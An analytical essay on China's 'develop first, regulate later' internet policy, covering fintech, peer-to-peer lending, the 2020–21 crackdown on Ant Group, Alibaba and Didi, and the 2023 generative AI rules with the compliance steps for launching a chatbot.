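# China's "develop first, regulate later" internet history as a guide for AI policy

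## What "develop first, regulate later" meant for China's internet before 2020

"Develop first, regulate later" (先发展后规范) is a Chinese expression for letting a new industry grow before the state writes binding rules for it. It roughly describes how China handled its internet companies from the early 2000s until November 2020, when regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In those years Alibaba, Tencent and others built shopping, payment, lending and transport businesses for hundreds of millions of people, for long stretches without licences or under laws that nobody enforced against them. Since 2023 Chinese scholars and outside analysts have argued over whether the same sequence suits artificial intelligence, and much of that argument depends on what the earlier policy was.

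### The phrase and its rivals

A close variant is 先发展后治理, "develop first, govern later". *中國互聯網行業反壟斷監管常態化的挑戰* (Liu Xu, 2023), a study of antitrust enforcement against Chinese internet companies, applies the phrase to competition policy and compares the field with environmental protection. Enforcement trailed far behind growth in both fields, and Liu Xu sees China moving in both towards "develop while regulating" (边发展边治理), which means writing and revising rules as an industry grows, without waiting for it to mature.

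The government's own term is "inclusive and prudent regulation" (包容审慎监管). The legal scholar Liu Quan (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, defines it as giving new kinds of business the time they need and room for error, while intervening in proportion to the public risk. Development and regulation are supposed to happen together, and Liu explicitly denies that the term means doing either one first.

That distinction is much less clear in practice. Liu Quan also recommends that regulators hold off writing rules for a business until they can judge its direction, and cites as a success WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, which officials decided to watch for a while before regulating. Watching for long enough amounts to developing first and regulating later, whatever the policy is called. Liu Quan concedes that nobody has an objective test for how much room is enough.

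Criminal law, contract law and limits on private lending rates always applied to internet companies, so none of these phrases means there were no rules. Often an old rule prohibited the new business, and officials tolerated it by not enforcing the rule.

The official formula also arrived late. In May 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, gave departments instructions on sharing-economy businesses and those in "Internet Plus", the government's programme for bringing the internet into every other industry. Departments could monitor businesses they did not yet understand and let them develop, but should tighten supervision where the potential risk was large. According to Liu Quan, the words "inclusive and prudent" first appeared together in a State Council document in January 2017.

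Five months later Premier Li Keqiang gave the formula its best-known illustration. According to the government's own account, *Premier Li urges inclusive attitude to further promote sharing economy* (2017), he told a State Council meeting on 21 June 2017 that WeChat could not have succeeded as it did had the government kept to its old-fashioned way of regulating. The blunter version, that there would be no WeChat at all, comes from a headline on the government's Chinese site, which the summary service getAbstract translated in *Chinese Premier Li Keqiang Encourages Sharing-Economy Business Models*. People who quote the remark tend to leave out what he added, that departments should not leave the market alone and that effective supervision was "more important than ever".

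The idea became law on 1 January 2020, ten months before the crackdown began, when the State Council's Regulation on Optimising the Business Environment took effect. Article 55, in the text posted by the Chongqing Municipal Government, requires government departments to apply inclusive and prudent regulation to new technologies, industries and business models. They must write rules suited to each type and leave enough room for development, while ensuring quality and safety. They may not simply ban new things or leave them unregulated. Read literally, Article 55 therefore outlaws the purest form of "develop first, regulate later".

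### Permissive on business, strict on speech

This tolerance applied only to economic regulation, meaning rules on licensing, competition, finance, data and consumers. Content control, or rules on what people may publish, was strict much earlier. The same company could face loose economic regulation and strict content control at once, and confusing the two leads people to believe, wrongly, that the Chinese internet was once simply free.

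Different agencies ran the two. On the economic side, the People's Bank of China, the central bank, handled payments. A banking regulator eventually took charge of online lending, and the transport ministry and city governments dealt with ride-hailing. Until 2018, three bodies enforced the competition law. The commerce ministry reviewed mergers, the National Development and Reform Commission policed prices, and the State Administration for Industry and Commerce handled other abuses of market power. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) then took over all three jobs.

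The Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, the State Council Information Office and a few press, broadcasting and culture regulators were responsible for online content. Near the end of Hu Jintao's time in office, the government set up a State Internet Information Office to coordinate them. That office, now known in English as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is the main regulator of online content and led the drafting of the later generative AI rules.

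Content regulators imposed rules before their industry had matured. The law firm Han Kun Law Offices explains in *《关于加强微博、微信等网络社交平台传播视听节目管理的通知》* that, under rules from 2007, companies offering video online needed a licence from the broadcasting regulator. In 2016 the regulator specified that this requirement covered video services on WeChat and the microblogging site Weibo. Li still cited WeChat as a product of regulatory restraint the following June.

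The authorities could close services abruptly. After the 2009 riots in Xinjiang, they cut off the whole region's internet, shut the domestic microblog Fanfou and blocked Twitter (Creemers, 2017, *Cyber China*). In 2013 the country's top court and top prosecutor made spreading false information punishable by up to three years in prison once 500 people had reposted it or 5,000 had viewed it.

Strict controls still had gaps. Creemers also describes real-name registration rules that companies widely ignored and officials rarely enforced, and propaganda departments that badly underestimated social media until about 2012. Two agencies fought over who could license the game *World of Warcraft*, which took it offline for a year. Still, nothing comparable to what happened to Fanfou occurred on the economic side.

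### Payments, ride-hailing and competition law

Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, appeared in 2004. The central bank's licensing system for such services took hold only in 2011, and they operated with a high degree of autonomy until then, according to *北京加强对网络金融的监管*, an analysis by Martin Chorzempa from the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington. Once users had moved money from a bank into an Alipay account, they could pay anyone else in the network without any bank seeing the transfers.

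Regulators remained lenient even after issuing licences. By 2016 Alipay, Tencent's equivalent and their smaller rivals were processing 100 trillion yuan a year, twice as much as a year earlier. Alipay had also attached an investment product, Yu'e Bao, to its accounts. In a 2019 lecture published as *信息科技与金融政策的相互作用*, Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of the central bank, said a big technology firm could go through such a product piece by piece and lean towards whichever regulator suited it. If the money in Yu'e Bao counted as deposits, the banking regulator's reserve and insurance requirements applied, but if it was a customer's payment balance, the central bank was responsible. Once Alipay linked it to a fund company, the securities regulator also had authority.

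Zhou also thought many payment companies cared less about payments than about the interest on their customers' balances. One of them, Shanghai Changgou, spent its customers' money and left a shortfall of about 800 million yuan. In August 2017 the central bank began to centralise the networks' payments and data, and it then made the companies keep more of their customers' money in accounts that pay no interest. Payments are the best case for the permissive approach, because the service survived the late rules and the known losses were small enough for the central bank to cover.

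Ride-hailing started from a different legal position because it broke existing taxi rules. In Jinan, transport officials fined a driver, Chen Chao, 20,000 yuan for carrying passengers through an app without a taxi permit. In a 2017 case that Liu Quan discusses, the appeal court agreed that Chen had broken the rules but cancelled the penalty. It reasoned that when a new thing meets a social need and promotes innovation, a court judging the harm should also consider how the public sees it.

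By then the central government had legalised ride-hailing through a regulation that took effect on 1 November 2016 (Toh, 2016, *China Could Be Letting Up on Ride-Hailing Restrictions*). Its loose wording left a lot to the cities, and several used the freedom to protect their taxi trade or their roads. Draft rules in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen admitted only drivers with local household registration. The market leader, Didi, said that fewer than 3 percent of its Shanghai drivers had it. When Tencent's founder asked Li Keqiang about the drafts, Li promised that the cities would listen to all parties. Many drivers carried on without the permits. Liu Quan describes violations as general even after legalisation, so the tolerated grey area that the law was meant to end continued in practice.

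Competition law is the starkest of these cases because the state had already written the rule. The Anti-Monopoly Law took effect on 1 August 2008, but Liu Xu finds that mainland antitrust agencies had not publicly penalised any Chinese internet company under it by the end of October 2020.

Regulators had opportunities to bring antitrust cases against internet companies. In 2010 Tencent stopped more than 600 million users of its QQ messenger from running QQ alongside antivirus software from its rival Qihoo 360. The block lasted less than two days but caused Qihoo to lose nearly a tenth of its users. Regulators stepped in to end it, but the agency responsible opened no public antitrust case. Qihoo sued, and in 2014 the Supreme People's Court held that Tencent did not have a dominant position. Liu Xu argues that other companies took the judgment as a sign of how much they could get away with.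 In 2015 the shopping site JD.com complained to the same agency that Alibaba was forcing merchants to choose between the two platforms. No public investigation followed. JD.com went to court instead, and the parties spent two years disputing which court should hear the case.

Mergers escaped review because of how most big Chinese internet companies are structured. They use a variable interest entity, in which an offshore company controls the Chinese business through contracts rather than shares. The commerce ministry did not accept merger filings from companies built this way. Alibaba disclosed this to its investors as a risk in 2017, because uncleared deals might later bring fines, but it kept buying companies. Liu Xu cites a count by the newspaper *Southern Weekly* of 763 acquisitions and investments by Tencent over twelve years, and 549 by Alibaba. Many would have been too small to need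 a filing. But the law's main tool for preventing market concentration was out of use while one or two firms came to dominate each of food delivery, ride-hailing and online ticketing.

### Peer-to-peer lending

Peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platforms match savers with people or small firms that want loans. China's first opened in 2007. Beijing encouraged the sector from 2012 to get credit to small businesses that state banks neglected, according to a South China Morning Post report on the sector's later clean-up. Outstanding loans grew from almost nothing in 2012 to 1.22 trillion yuan in December 2017, a figure from Bloomberg's *China's Peer-to-Peer Lending Purge Leaves $115 Billion in Losses* (2020).

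Peer-to-peer lending platforms were legally limited to passing on information, but a great many took in savers' money and lent it out. The finance researcher Wang Jingyi, in *P2P给我们带来了哪些教训*, identifies this as the root of the collapse. These platforms pooled deposits, promised savers their money back before borrowers had to repay it, and relied on new deposits to cover the difference. When credit conditions changed at the end of 2017, heavily indebted platforms could not pay, and a wave of failures followed in 2018. Many of the victims were retired workers to whom operators had promised returns of up to 15 percent.

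How many platforms there were depends on who is counting:

- The research portal Wangdaizhijia counted more than 3,600 functioning platforms at the peak in November 2015, a figure in Caixin's *Charts of the Day* (2019).
- The banking regulator put the peak at about 5,000, as Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020) reported.
- The South China Morning Post gives more than 6,000, and Bloomberg almost 6,600.

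Bloomberg's number also came from Wangdaizhijia, which it cited as WDZJ, so the portal must have been counting two different things. The larger total probably includes platforms that had already failed.

Sources don't dispute how peer-to-peer (P2P) lending ended. Guo Shuqing, the banking regulator's chairman, said in August 2020 that 29 platforms were left. Caixin's *China's 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020) counted three in early November and put the number of investors at the industry's peak at 50 million. By mid-November, no platforms were left.

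The P2P lending platforms closed without repaying all their investors, who were still owed more than 800 billion yuan (about US$115 billion) in August 2020. Six months later, police had recovered assets worth a little over 80 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021), or roughly a tenth of the amount owed. The 800 billion figure may understate the losses because, as Wang points out, some savers had by then settled for less than they were owed, or for shopping vouchers.

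The permissive years are hardest to defend in the case of P2P lending, because later regulation cannot return money that is already lost. In 2019 Zhou compared P2P with bike-sharing. He said the loss is limited when a bike-sharing company spends its investors' money and fails, but he expected P2P losses to be several orders of magnitude larger. Even Liu Quan, who favours the inclusive and prudent approach, counts P2P as a failure by that approach's own standard, because there was too much inclusion and too little prudence.

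Missing rules were only part of the problem. Regulators had said at the end of 2015 that platforms could act only as intermediaries, and Wang dates the complete set of rules to August 2017, before the worst failures. But local governments were slow to apply the rules, and compliance deadlines kept slipping.

### Policy or weakness

Did China choose to hold back, or did its regulators simply fail to act?

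There is good evidence that officials chose to regulate lightly. In June 2015 a State Council meeting under Li approved an action plan for Internet Plus, whose target fields already included artificial intelligence. The meeting ordered officials to remove rules that hindered the programme and to ease market entry, according to Tanaka's (2015) summary in *景気のテコ入れ（２）*. A week after his WeChat remark, Li told the World Economic Forum's summer meeting that inclusive and prudent regulation had helped e-commerce, mobile payment and bike-sharing grow fast and soundly, according to the text carried by Huanqiu (2017). Zhou, whose central bank had to decide about payment licences, said that financial policy should tolerate new technology and accept that some of it would fail. He worried that withholding a licence could stop something useful from developing.

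The late date of these statements weakens them as evidence. Alipay had operated for more than a decade before anyone in government called its treatment inclusive and prudent. By 2017 Li was describing a success, which is easy to attribute to a plan in hindsight.

Zhou's own lecture gives a different account of P2P lending. The central bank and the banking regulator had doubts from the start, he recalled, including whether the platforms were really unlicensed banks. But enthusiasm for Internet Plus was at its height, and leaders with no responsibility for finance wanted credit for students or farmers. Under this pressure, the regulators decided to supervise only the companies they had licensed, which left no one supervising platforms that never applied for a licence. When the losses mounted, senior leaders asked who was in charge, and the job finally went to the banking regulator.

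The division between Beijing and the provinces made this worse. In *金融央地关系视角下的 P2P 网络借贷监管*, a working paper from a Peking University centre co-founded by Ant Group (then called Ant Financial), Guo Feng (2016) found that local authorities where a platform was registered were to do most of the supervising, although the platform could easily do business anywhere in the country. Some local governments welcomed the industry and others shunned it. Wang judges that local regulators had the will to act but lacked the means. Platform owners finally responded when they were threatened with prison.

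The two explanations are compatible. Leaders' praise for the new industries made it riskier for any single agency to obstruct them, so the regulators' timidity over P2P partly resulted from the policy. Savers also noticed the praise. One investor who lost money told the South China Morning Post, in *China's P2P 'financial refugees' face never ending wait*, that P2P had felt like "something encouraged by the government".

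The state could also act when it wanted to. In 2017 seven agencies banned initial coin offerings, which raise money by selling digital tokens. Chorzempa says regulators would once have avoided dealing with these offerings, and links the change to the collapse in December 2015 of Ezubao, a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme that had presented itself as online finance. Financial regulation was already tightening three years before the crackdown.

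Competition policy is the case where it is hardest to tell whether the government chose not to act or was too weak to. Xi Jinping complained in April 2016 that some internet companies were abusing dominant positions, yet no public case followed for more than four years. Staffing suggests weakness, as a delegate to the national legislature reported in 2021 that SAMR's antitrust bureau had fewer than 50 posts, against 408 staff at Germany's Federal Cartel Office. But the small staff may itself have been a choice, since the government decides the size of its agencies and had never been short of people to monitor what was said online.

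## The 2020–21 crackdown on Ant Group and the platforms

In November 2020, Chinese regulators began a series of actions against the country's platform and financial technology companies. They started with Ant Group, which was days away from raising US$34.5 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, then the largest share sale ever attempted. They went on to penalise Alibaba for abusing its market power and Didi for breaking data laws. Ant paid a fine in July 2023, as the campaign was ending.

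### How regulators stopped Ant's share sale

Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, criticised financial regulation at a conference in Shanghai on 24 October 2020. According to a translation on the blog Interconnected, he compared the Basel Accords, the international capital rules for banks, to a seniors' club. He said the accords treat the illnesses of old financial systems, while China hardly had a system at all. He accused banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they lend against collateral, and said good innovation fears only being regulated in yesterday's way. But he conceded that society would fall into chaos if innovation ran too far ahead of regulation.

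A week later Vice Premier Liu He told the state's financial stability committee that fintech companies must meet the same requirements as traditional financial companies, according to BloombergQuint's *Why China Changed the Rules on Jack Ma's Ant Group*. On 2 November four regulators called in Ma and Ant's two top executives. China Daily lists the regulators as the central bank, the banking and insurance regulator, the securities regulator and the foreign exchange administration. The central bank and the banking regulator published draft rules for online microlenders the same day.

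On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) was based on Article 26 of the measures for registering new shares on its technology board and Article 60 of the exchange's review rules. The exchange reasoned that, after the interview and the change in regulation, Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing or disclosure. Ant suspended the Hong Kong part of the sale half an hour later.

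Along with the microlending draft, Ant faced new capital rules for financial conglomerates. Fortune's *China tells Ant it can't go public until capital shortfall is fixed* (2020) reported that regulators told Ant to satisfy these rules, which had taken effect at the start of that month.

### The 30% rule in numbers

Ant's credit business found borrowers through the Alipay app, assessed their credit using the app's data and passed most of the lending to about 100 partner banks. According to Ant Group's October 2020 prospectus, the outstanding loans were 1.7 trillion yuan to consumers and 0.4 trillion yuan to small businesses. About 98 percent of this lending was funded by partners or sold to investors as securities, and Ant's own subsidiaries held the rest.

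Under Article 15 of the draft, an online microlender had to fund at least 30 percent of any loan it made jointly with a bank. Article 12 limited its borrowing for this purpose to five times its net assets, with bank and shareholder loans capped at one times net assets and bonds and securitised loans at four times. Han Kun notes that the banking regulator had already imposed this borrowing limit in September 2020, before Ma's speech.

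How much capital Ant would have needed depends on which loans count as joint. Caixin's *Why Ant Group's IPO May Stay on Ice for a While* (2020) reports that Ant only helped to market about two thirds of the 1.75 trillion yuan it lent in cooperation with banks, and put its own money into the rest. Most contemporary estimates left out this distinction. The table shows both versions, in billions of yuan.

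| | All consumer loans | Only loans Ant co-funded |
|---|---|---|
| Loans covered by the rule | 1,700 | about 583 |
| Ant's share at 30 percent | 510 | 175 |
| Net assets needed at the five-times limit | 102 | 35 |
| Net assets its microlenders held | 35 | 35 |

The left-hand column is close to an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein, quoted by BloombergQuint, of 520 billion yuan in lending and 104 billion in net assets. Ant's lending units needed three times the capital they had on this reading, but already had enough on the narrow one, which ignores securitised loans that also counted towards the borrowing limit. Both columns assume Ant would keep lending as much as before and fund its whole share with borrowed money. If the units also lent out their own capital, the 102 billion would fall to 85 billion.

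The calculation also helps explain a discrepancy in press reports. Caixin wrote that the draft capped leverage at 16 times net assets, compared with more than 60 times at Ant. The figure of 16 probably combines the two limits, since a lender that can borrow five times its capital and must fund 30 percent of each loan can support loans of about 16.7 times its capital. Ant's 2.15 trillion yuan in loans was about 61 times the 35 billion yuan its microlenders held.

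Ant could have covered the shortfall, which was 67 billion yuan on the broad reading. The prospectus shows 71 billion in cash and 215 billion in equity across the group. The rule hurt Ant because it changed the kind of business investors were buying. Credit brought in 39 percent of Ant's revenue in the first half of 2020, and only about a twentieth of that credit revenue was interest earned by Ant's own subsidiaries. The rest was mostly fees, which could grow without any new capital while the banks carried the losses. A company that has to put up capital for every loan grows more slowly and earns less on each yuan of capital, as banks do.

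Analysts cut their estimates of Ant's value. Investors had valued it at 4.4 times the book value of its assets, compared with about twice for the leading global banks, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. The research firm Morningstar therefore expected Ant's value to fall by 25 to 50 percent. Ji Shaofeng, a microlending analyst, told Caixin that he expected Ant's annual profit from credit to fall from 10 billion yuan to 4 billion, and its total value from nearly 2 trillion yuan to less than 1.5 trillion.

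The legal database China Justice Observer lists the draft, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Online Microfinance Business* (2020), as not yet in force. The banking regulator reached the same result by regulating the banks. In February 2021 it told them that from 1 January 2022 a platform must fund at least 30 percent of any loan it made jointly with a bank, according to Pinsent Masons. The regulator also banned banks from outsourcing the main steps of risk control and capped each bank's joint lending with all partners at half of its loans.

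### Alibaba, Didi and the fine on Ant

SAMR, the market regulator, used the competition law against Alibaba over its exclusive deals with merchants, which JD.com had complained about in 2015. The State Council had told SAMR in August 2019 to punish such conduct, and that November officials warned companies in Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, that they would open cases "at an appropriate time". Liu Xu notes that they waited until 24 December 2020 to open the case against Alibaba.

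On 10 April 2021 SAMR fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan for restricting whom its trading partners could deal with, which the Anti-Monopoly Law forbids dominant companies from doing. The fine was 4 percent of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, the base SAMR used, though Liu Xu describes it as 4 percent of the company's 2020 sales. That October SAMR penalised the food delivery company Meituan for the same practice.

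Didi's case concerned data. The company raised US$4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app for collecting personal information illegally. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and fined its chairman and its president 1 million yuan each. The last two laws had come into force in September and November 2021, while the investigation was under way.

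Ant's own penalty came last, in July 2023, when financial regulators led by the central bank fined it 7.12 billion yuan, citing breaches of several financial laws covering consumer protection, payments, money-laundering controls and fund sales. By then, as Shi Weijun recounts for the business school CKGSB, Ant had been forced to restructure as a financial holding company with minimum capital requirements. Ma, who had controlled more than half of its shares, had cut his stake to 6.2 percent.

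### What it cost and what it achieved

Chinese platform companies lost more than US$1.1 trillion in market value, according to a total Deutsche Welle compiled from press reports in July 2023. The crackdown did not cause all of that loss. Property developers defaulted from late 2021, Shanghai was locked down in spring 2022, and in March 2022 the US securities regulator named five Chinese companies for possible delisting. Xibai Xu, one of several experts ChinaFile consulted in May 2022, says the regulator's move set off a massive sell-off.

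Share prices on the days when regulators acted give cleaner evidence. Alibaba's New York shares fell 13 percent on 24 December 2020, when SAMR opened its case. The property crisis had not yet begun, and China had few Covid infections. On the first trading day after the record fine, its Hong Kong shares rose more than 6 percent. Investors seem to have feared an open-ended investigation more than a large but known penalty.

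The fall in new firms is dramatic but much harder to interpret. The data company IT Juzi counted 51,302 start-ups founded in China in 2018 and 1,202 in 2023, the Financial Times reported in 2024. Such databases tend to find young companies late, often when they raise money, so the latest counts are too low. The peak also came two years before the crackdown. Investment by the largest platforms peaked in 2018 too, at 151 deals for Tencent and 121 for Alibaba, according to a *Southern Weekly* count cited by Liu Xu. The crackdown probably deepened a decline that was already under way, but these counts cannot show by how much.

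The crackdown brought visible gains in competition. Alibaba stopped enforcing exclusive deals once SAMR opened its case, and then cut fees to keep merchants. By November 2022 shoppers on its sites could pay in instalments with ordinary bank credit cards, after years in which Ant's Alipay had been the only option. In July 2021 SAMR blocked the merger of Huya and Douyu, two game-streaming companies in which Tencent had stakes. It was SAMR's first ban on a merger between Chinese companies.

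Other markets opened only partly. After the industry ministry told platforms in September 2021 to stop blocking each other's links, Tencent gradually let WeChat users share links to Alibaba's shops but kept blocking Douyin, its rival in short video. Liu Xu argues that this happened because the ministry had no antitrust case or heavy fine behind its demand.

In theory, the crackdown's largest benefit was lower financial risk, but this is also the hardest benefit to measure. Ant earned fees on loan volume while banks bore nearly all the defaults, so Ant had a reason to lend too much. Requiring it to hold a 30 percent stake in the loans weakens that incentive. But Ant had not failed, so nobody can say what losses the rule prevented.

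The crackdown gave borrowers more protection but reduced their access to credit. A banking official complained in November 2020 that Huabei, Ant's main consumer credit product, worked like a credit card with higher charges. But three quarters of Chinese adults had no credit card at the end of 2019, according to a consultancy's figures in Ant Group's prospectus, and many of them had no other lender.

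### Too late, mistaken or political

Some analysts argue that the correction was abrupt because regulation came too late. The Ant rules support this view. Regulators had been considering such rules for at least a year, and the borrowing limit came before Jack Ma spoke. Rui Ma, another of ChinaFile's experts, says the antitrust, privacy and cybersecurity rules of those years had also been in preparation for a long time. The P2P collapse had just shown the danger of letting supervision fall far behind online lending.

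However, the regulators' lateness does not explain the timing. The securities regulator had approved Ant's listing less than two weeks before the suspension, when officials already knew how the company made its money. *Postponed Ant Group IPO a legal decision by Shanghai bourse* (Shi Jing, 2020) reported the regulator's defence that fintech supervision had changed in ways that could affect Ant's structure and profits. An unnamed person familiar with the decision told Caixin that investors might have lost even more if the rules had changed after the listing. That is a good reason to stop a sale once new rules are out, but it does not explain why the rules came out three days before trading.

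A second view is that the correction itself was the mistake. Ma made an early version of this argument in his speech, and parts of the draft look excessive. Han Kun notes that the draft required 5 billion yuan of capital from a microlender operating nationally, while a proposed banking law required 2 billion from a private bank, even though microlenders cannot take deposits. The firm expected most of the roughly 250 online microlenders to lose their national business, leaving the market to a few giants. The draft also gave existing lenders one to three years to comply, so regulators did not see an emergency.

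The 30 percent rule is easier to defend, because it dealt with a real flaw in Ant's incentives and the regulator later introduced it with ten months' notice. The mistake in Ant's case was mainly one of timing, since if the central bank had proposed the rule in 2018, Ant could have sold its shares at a price that reflected it.

The remaining explanation is political control. Graham Webster, also writing in ChinaFile, says the measures against Ant and Didi seemed punitive and were aimed at companies that "appeared to question or defy central authority". Xu thinks the Communist Party wants comprehensive control over where and how the private sector develops. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2020 that Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop Ant's listing. Ma's loss of control over Ant also fits this explanation.

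But punishing Ma would not have required rules for a whole industry. Caixin (2020) reported that the draft rules also threatened the listing of JD Digits, the finance arm of Alibaba's rival JD.com, whose prospectus showed that its microlending would fail several of the new requirements. Tencent's payment company paid a large fine alongside Ant in 2023. The evidence best fits the view that financial regulators had a real gap to close, and that Ma's speech and Ant's approaching share sale led China's leaders to close it immediately and publicly.

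### Why regulation swings

The legal scholar Angela Zhang offers a general explanation in *High Wire* (2024). She describes Chinese regulation as a pyramid, with the top leadership above the regulatory agencies, the agencies above the companies, and the platforms' users and workers at the bottom. Leaders cannot follow every industry, so they rely on the agencies for information and give them broad signals about priorities. When leaders signal that growth is the priority, an agency that intervenes risks blame for hurting a favoured industry. Companies lobby to keep regulation light, and problems build up without the leaders noticing.

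Eventually a crisis or public outcry gets the top leaders' attention, and they signal that they want tougher regulation. Each agency then has reason to prove its loyalty and expand its authority, so several act at once and harshly. Chinese courts rarely restrain them, and companies seldom dare to sue. The economic damage becomes clear only later, when leaders change the signal again and the agencies retreat. Zhang therefore sees lax and harsh regulation as products of the same system.

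Her account fits the speed of events in 2020, when four financial regulators, the stock exchange and SAMR all acted within two months. It also combines the explanations based on late regulation and politics, because in her model a political signal triggers overdue regulation. It explains the timing less well, since neither Xi's complaint in 2016 nor the State Council's instruction in 2019 prompted a case. The theory is hard to use for prediction because one can always say afterwards that the earlier signals were too weak.

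### "Normalised" supervision

Officials changed their message again in 2022, as lockdowns weakened the economy. In March Liu He called for "standardized, transparent, and predictable" regulation, and in April the Politburo promised to support the internet economy. That December the party's annual economic conference dropped its slogan about preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital" and called for "normalised" supervision (常态化监管), meaning routine enforcement in place of campaigns. Gan Lin, the head of the antitrust bureau, said in April 2023 that this covered warning talks and guidance as well as penalties. Liu Xu doubts that the bureau can do all this, because he estimates that it would still have no more than 80 enforcement staff by the end of that year. He also objects that outsiders cannot check what officials and a company agree in a private talk.

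On 12 July 2023, days after the fine on Ant, Premier Li Qiang met executives from Alibaba's cloud business, Douyin, the shopping company Pinduoduo and others. He promised them transparent, predictable rules and lower compliance costs. *Official love for platform companies*, in the newsletter Sinocism, declared the crackdown over but said the earlier growth and profit margins were unlikely to return. On 13 July the CAC released its final rules for generative AI. *Editor's note for July 13, 2023* (Goldkorn, 2023) pointed out the coincidence.

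Legislation has continued at a calmer pace. In early July 2026, SAMR and the commerce ministry published a draft amendment to the e-commerce law for public comment. In *China Moves to Govern the Platform Economy It Built*, a column on a state-run news site, Hasan Muhammad (2026) describes twenty provisions that would extend a law written for online marketplaces to delivery, payments, data infrastructure and automated shopping agents. Regulators would get options between a fixed fine and a suspension order, which should make moderate enforcement easier. But public consultation does not guarantee a gradual process. The microlending draft of November 2020 was also open for comment, and the exchange stopped Ant's listing a month before the consultation ended.

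## Where the generative AI rules since 2023 are strict and where they are lenient

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, came out on 13 July, the day after Premier Li Qiang reassured platform executives, and took effect on 15 August. Between April and July the government dropped or softened most of the duties that developers could not have met, but left the political duties almost unchanged.

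### From the April draft to the July rules

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The final wording below is from the entry *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

| | April draft | July Interim Measures |
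|---|---|---|
| Scope | "research, development, and use" of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the mainland public; research and internal use exempt |
| Training data | Must "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | "Employ effective measures to increase the quality of training data" |
| Output | "shall be true and accurate" | "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
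| After a bad answer | Prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means | Stop it, retrain and report it to regulators; no deadline |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warning, correction order, suspension or termination, fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warning, correction order, suspension |
| Issued by | The CAC alone | The CAC and six other bodies |
| General approach | No formula | "tolerant and cautious graded management by category" |

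The changes to the requirements on data and output matter most. Nobody can guarantee that billions of web pages are true or that a chatbot will never make a mistake, so nearly every provider would have breached the draft rules on the day they took effect. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, call the standard "effectively impossible" in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). The final rules require providers to work toward accuracy rather than guarantee it.

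The change in scope is probably smaller than it appears in English translation. In Chinese, Article 2 of the draft can be read as covering only those who develop or use generative AI products to serve the public. But companies could not rely on that reading. Han Kun judged that the explicit exemption made compliance much easier for model developers and for firms using AI in their own offices.

Deleting the fine also changed little. A maximum of 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) would not have worried Baidu or Alibaba, and both versions refer most violations to the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws. The CAC had used those laws to fine Didi 8 billion yuan the year before. PwC nevertheless saw the deletion as a shift towards guiding companies to correct mistakes before punishing them.

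The final rules on political content are in places stricter than the draft. Both versions ban inciting subversion, separatism and the overthrow of the socialist system. The final rules, issued in July, also ban content that harms "the nation's image" and require providers to report illegal output to the authorities, but they drop a vaguer ban on content that might upset the economic or social order. They also drop the draft's ban on providers profiling users from what they type.

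The Chinese text of Article 3 uses 包容审慎 ("inclusive and prudent"), the formula Li Keqiang had applied to WeChat and bike-sharing. According to the official promulgation notice, the CAC adopted the measures on 23 May, only six weeks after releasing the draft, and six other bodies agreed to them before publication. The state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), signed second. Neither the market regulator SAMR nor any financial regulator signed.

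### Opening a chatbot to the public

A company that has trained its own language model and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot has to do roughly the following.

1. **Find out which procedure applies.** Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Interim Measures do not define this, but a general chatbot normally qualifies. A company with its own model has to file with the CAC. One whose app merely calls a model that someone else has filed registers with the local cyberspace office.
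2. **Put the training data in order.** The data and any underlying model must come from lawful sources, and personal information generally requires consent. If people label the data, the company must write clear rules for them, train them and spot-check their work.
3. **Carry out a security assessment.** The details are in a technical standard, the Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services. Its February 2024 version requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass by blocking everything.
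4. **File.** Companies submit their algorithms through a CAC website. Both the business running the app and the one supplying the technology have to do this, as Han Kun (2023) explains. The filing of the generative AI service itself goes through the local cyberspace office.
5. **Display the result.** The service must show the name of the model and its filing number in a prominent place or on its product page.
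6. **Police the service after launch.** The provider bears responsibility for output as the producer of online content. It must label generated images and video, run a complaints channel, stop illegal output, and act against users who break the law. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works.

The written rules do not make the fourth step a licence. The April draft required companies to submit a security assessment "before" serving the public, but Article 17 of the final rules omits that word, and the 2022 algorithm rules it refers to allow filing up to ten working days after a service starts. In practice, companies wait for the CAC's approval. Sheehan and Singer describe specialised CAC teams checking how models respond to politically sensitive questions, and the agency approving applications. Officials are stricter here than the written rules, whereas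 before 2020 they were often more lenient towards internet businesses than the rules were.

If the company keeps the same model for its own staff, who use it to draft contracts and search internal files, the Interim Measures do not apply. The company does not need a filing, test questions or a complaints channel, although it must still follow the general laws on data and personal information. The Measures apply once the company lets the public use the model, including through a programming interface.

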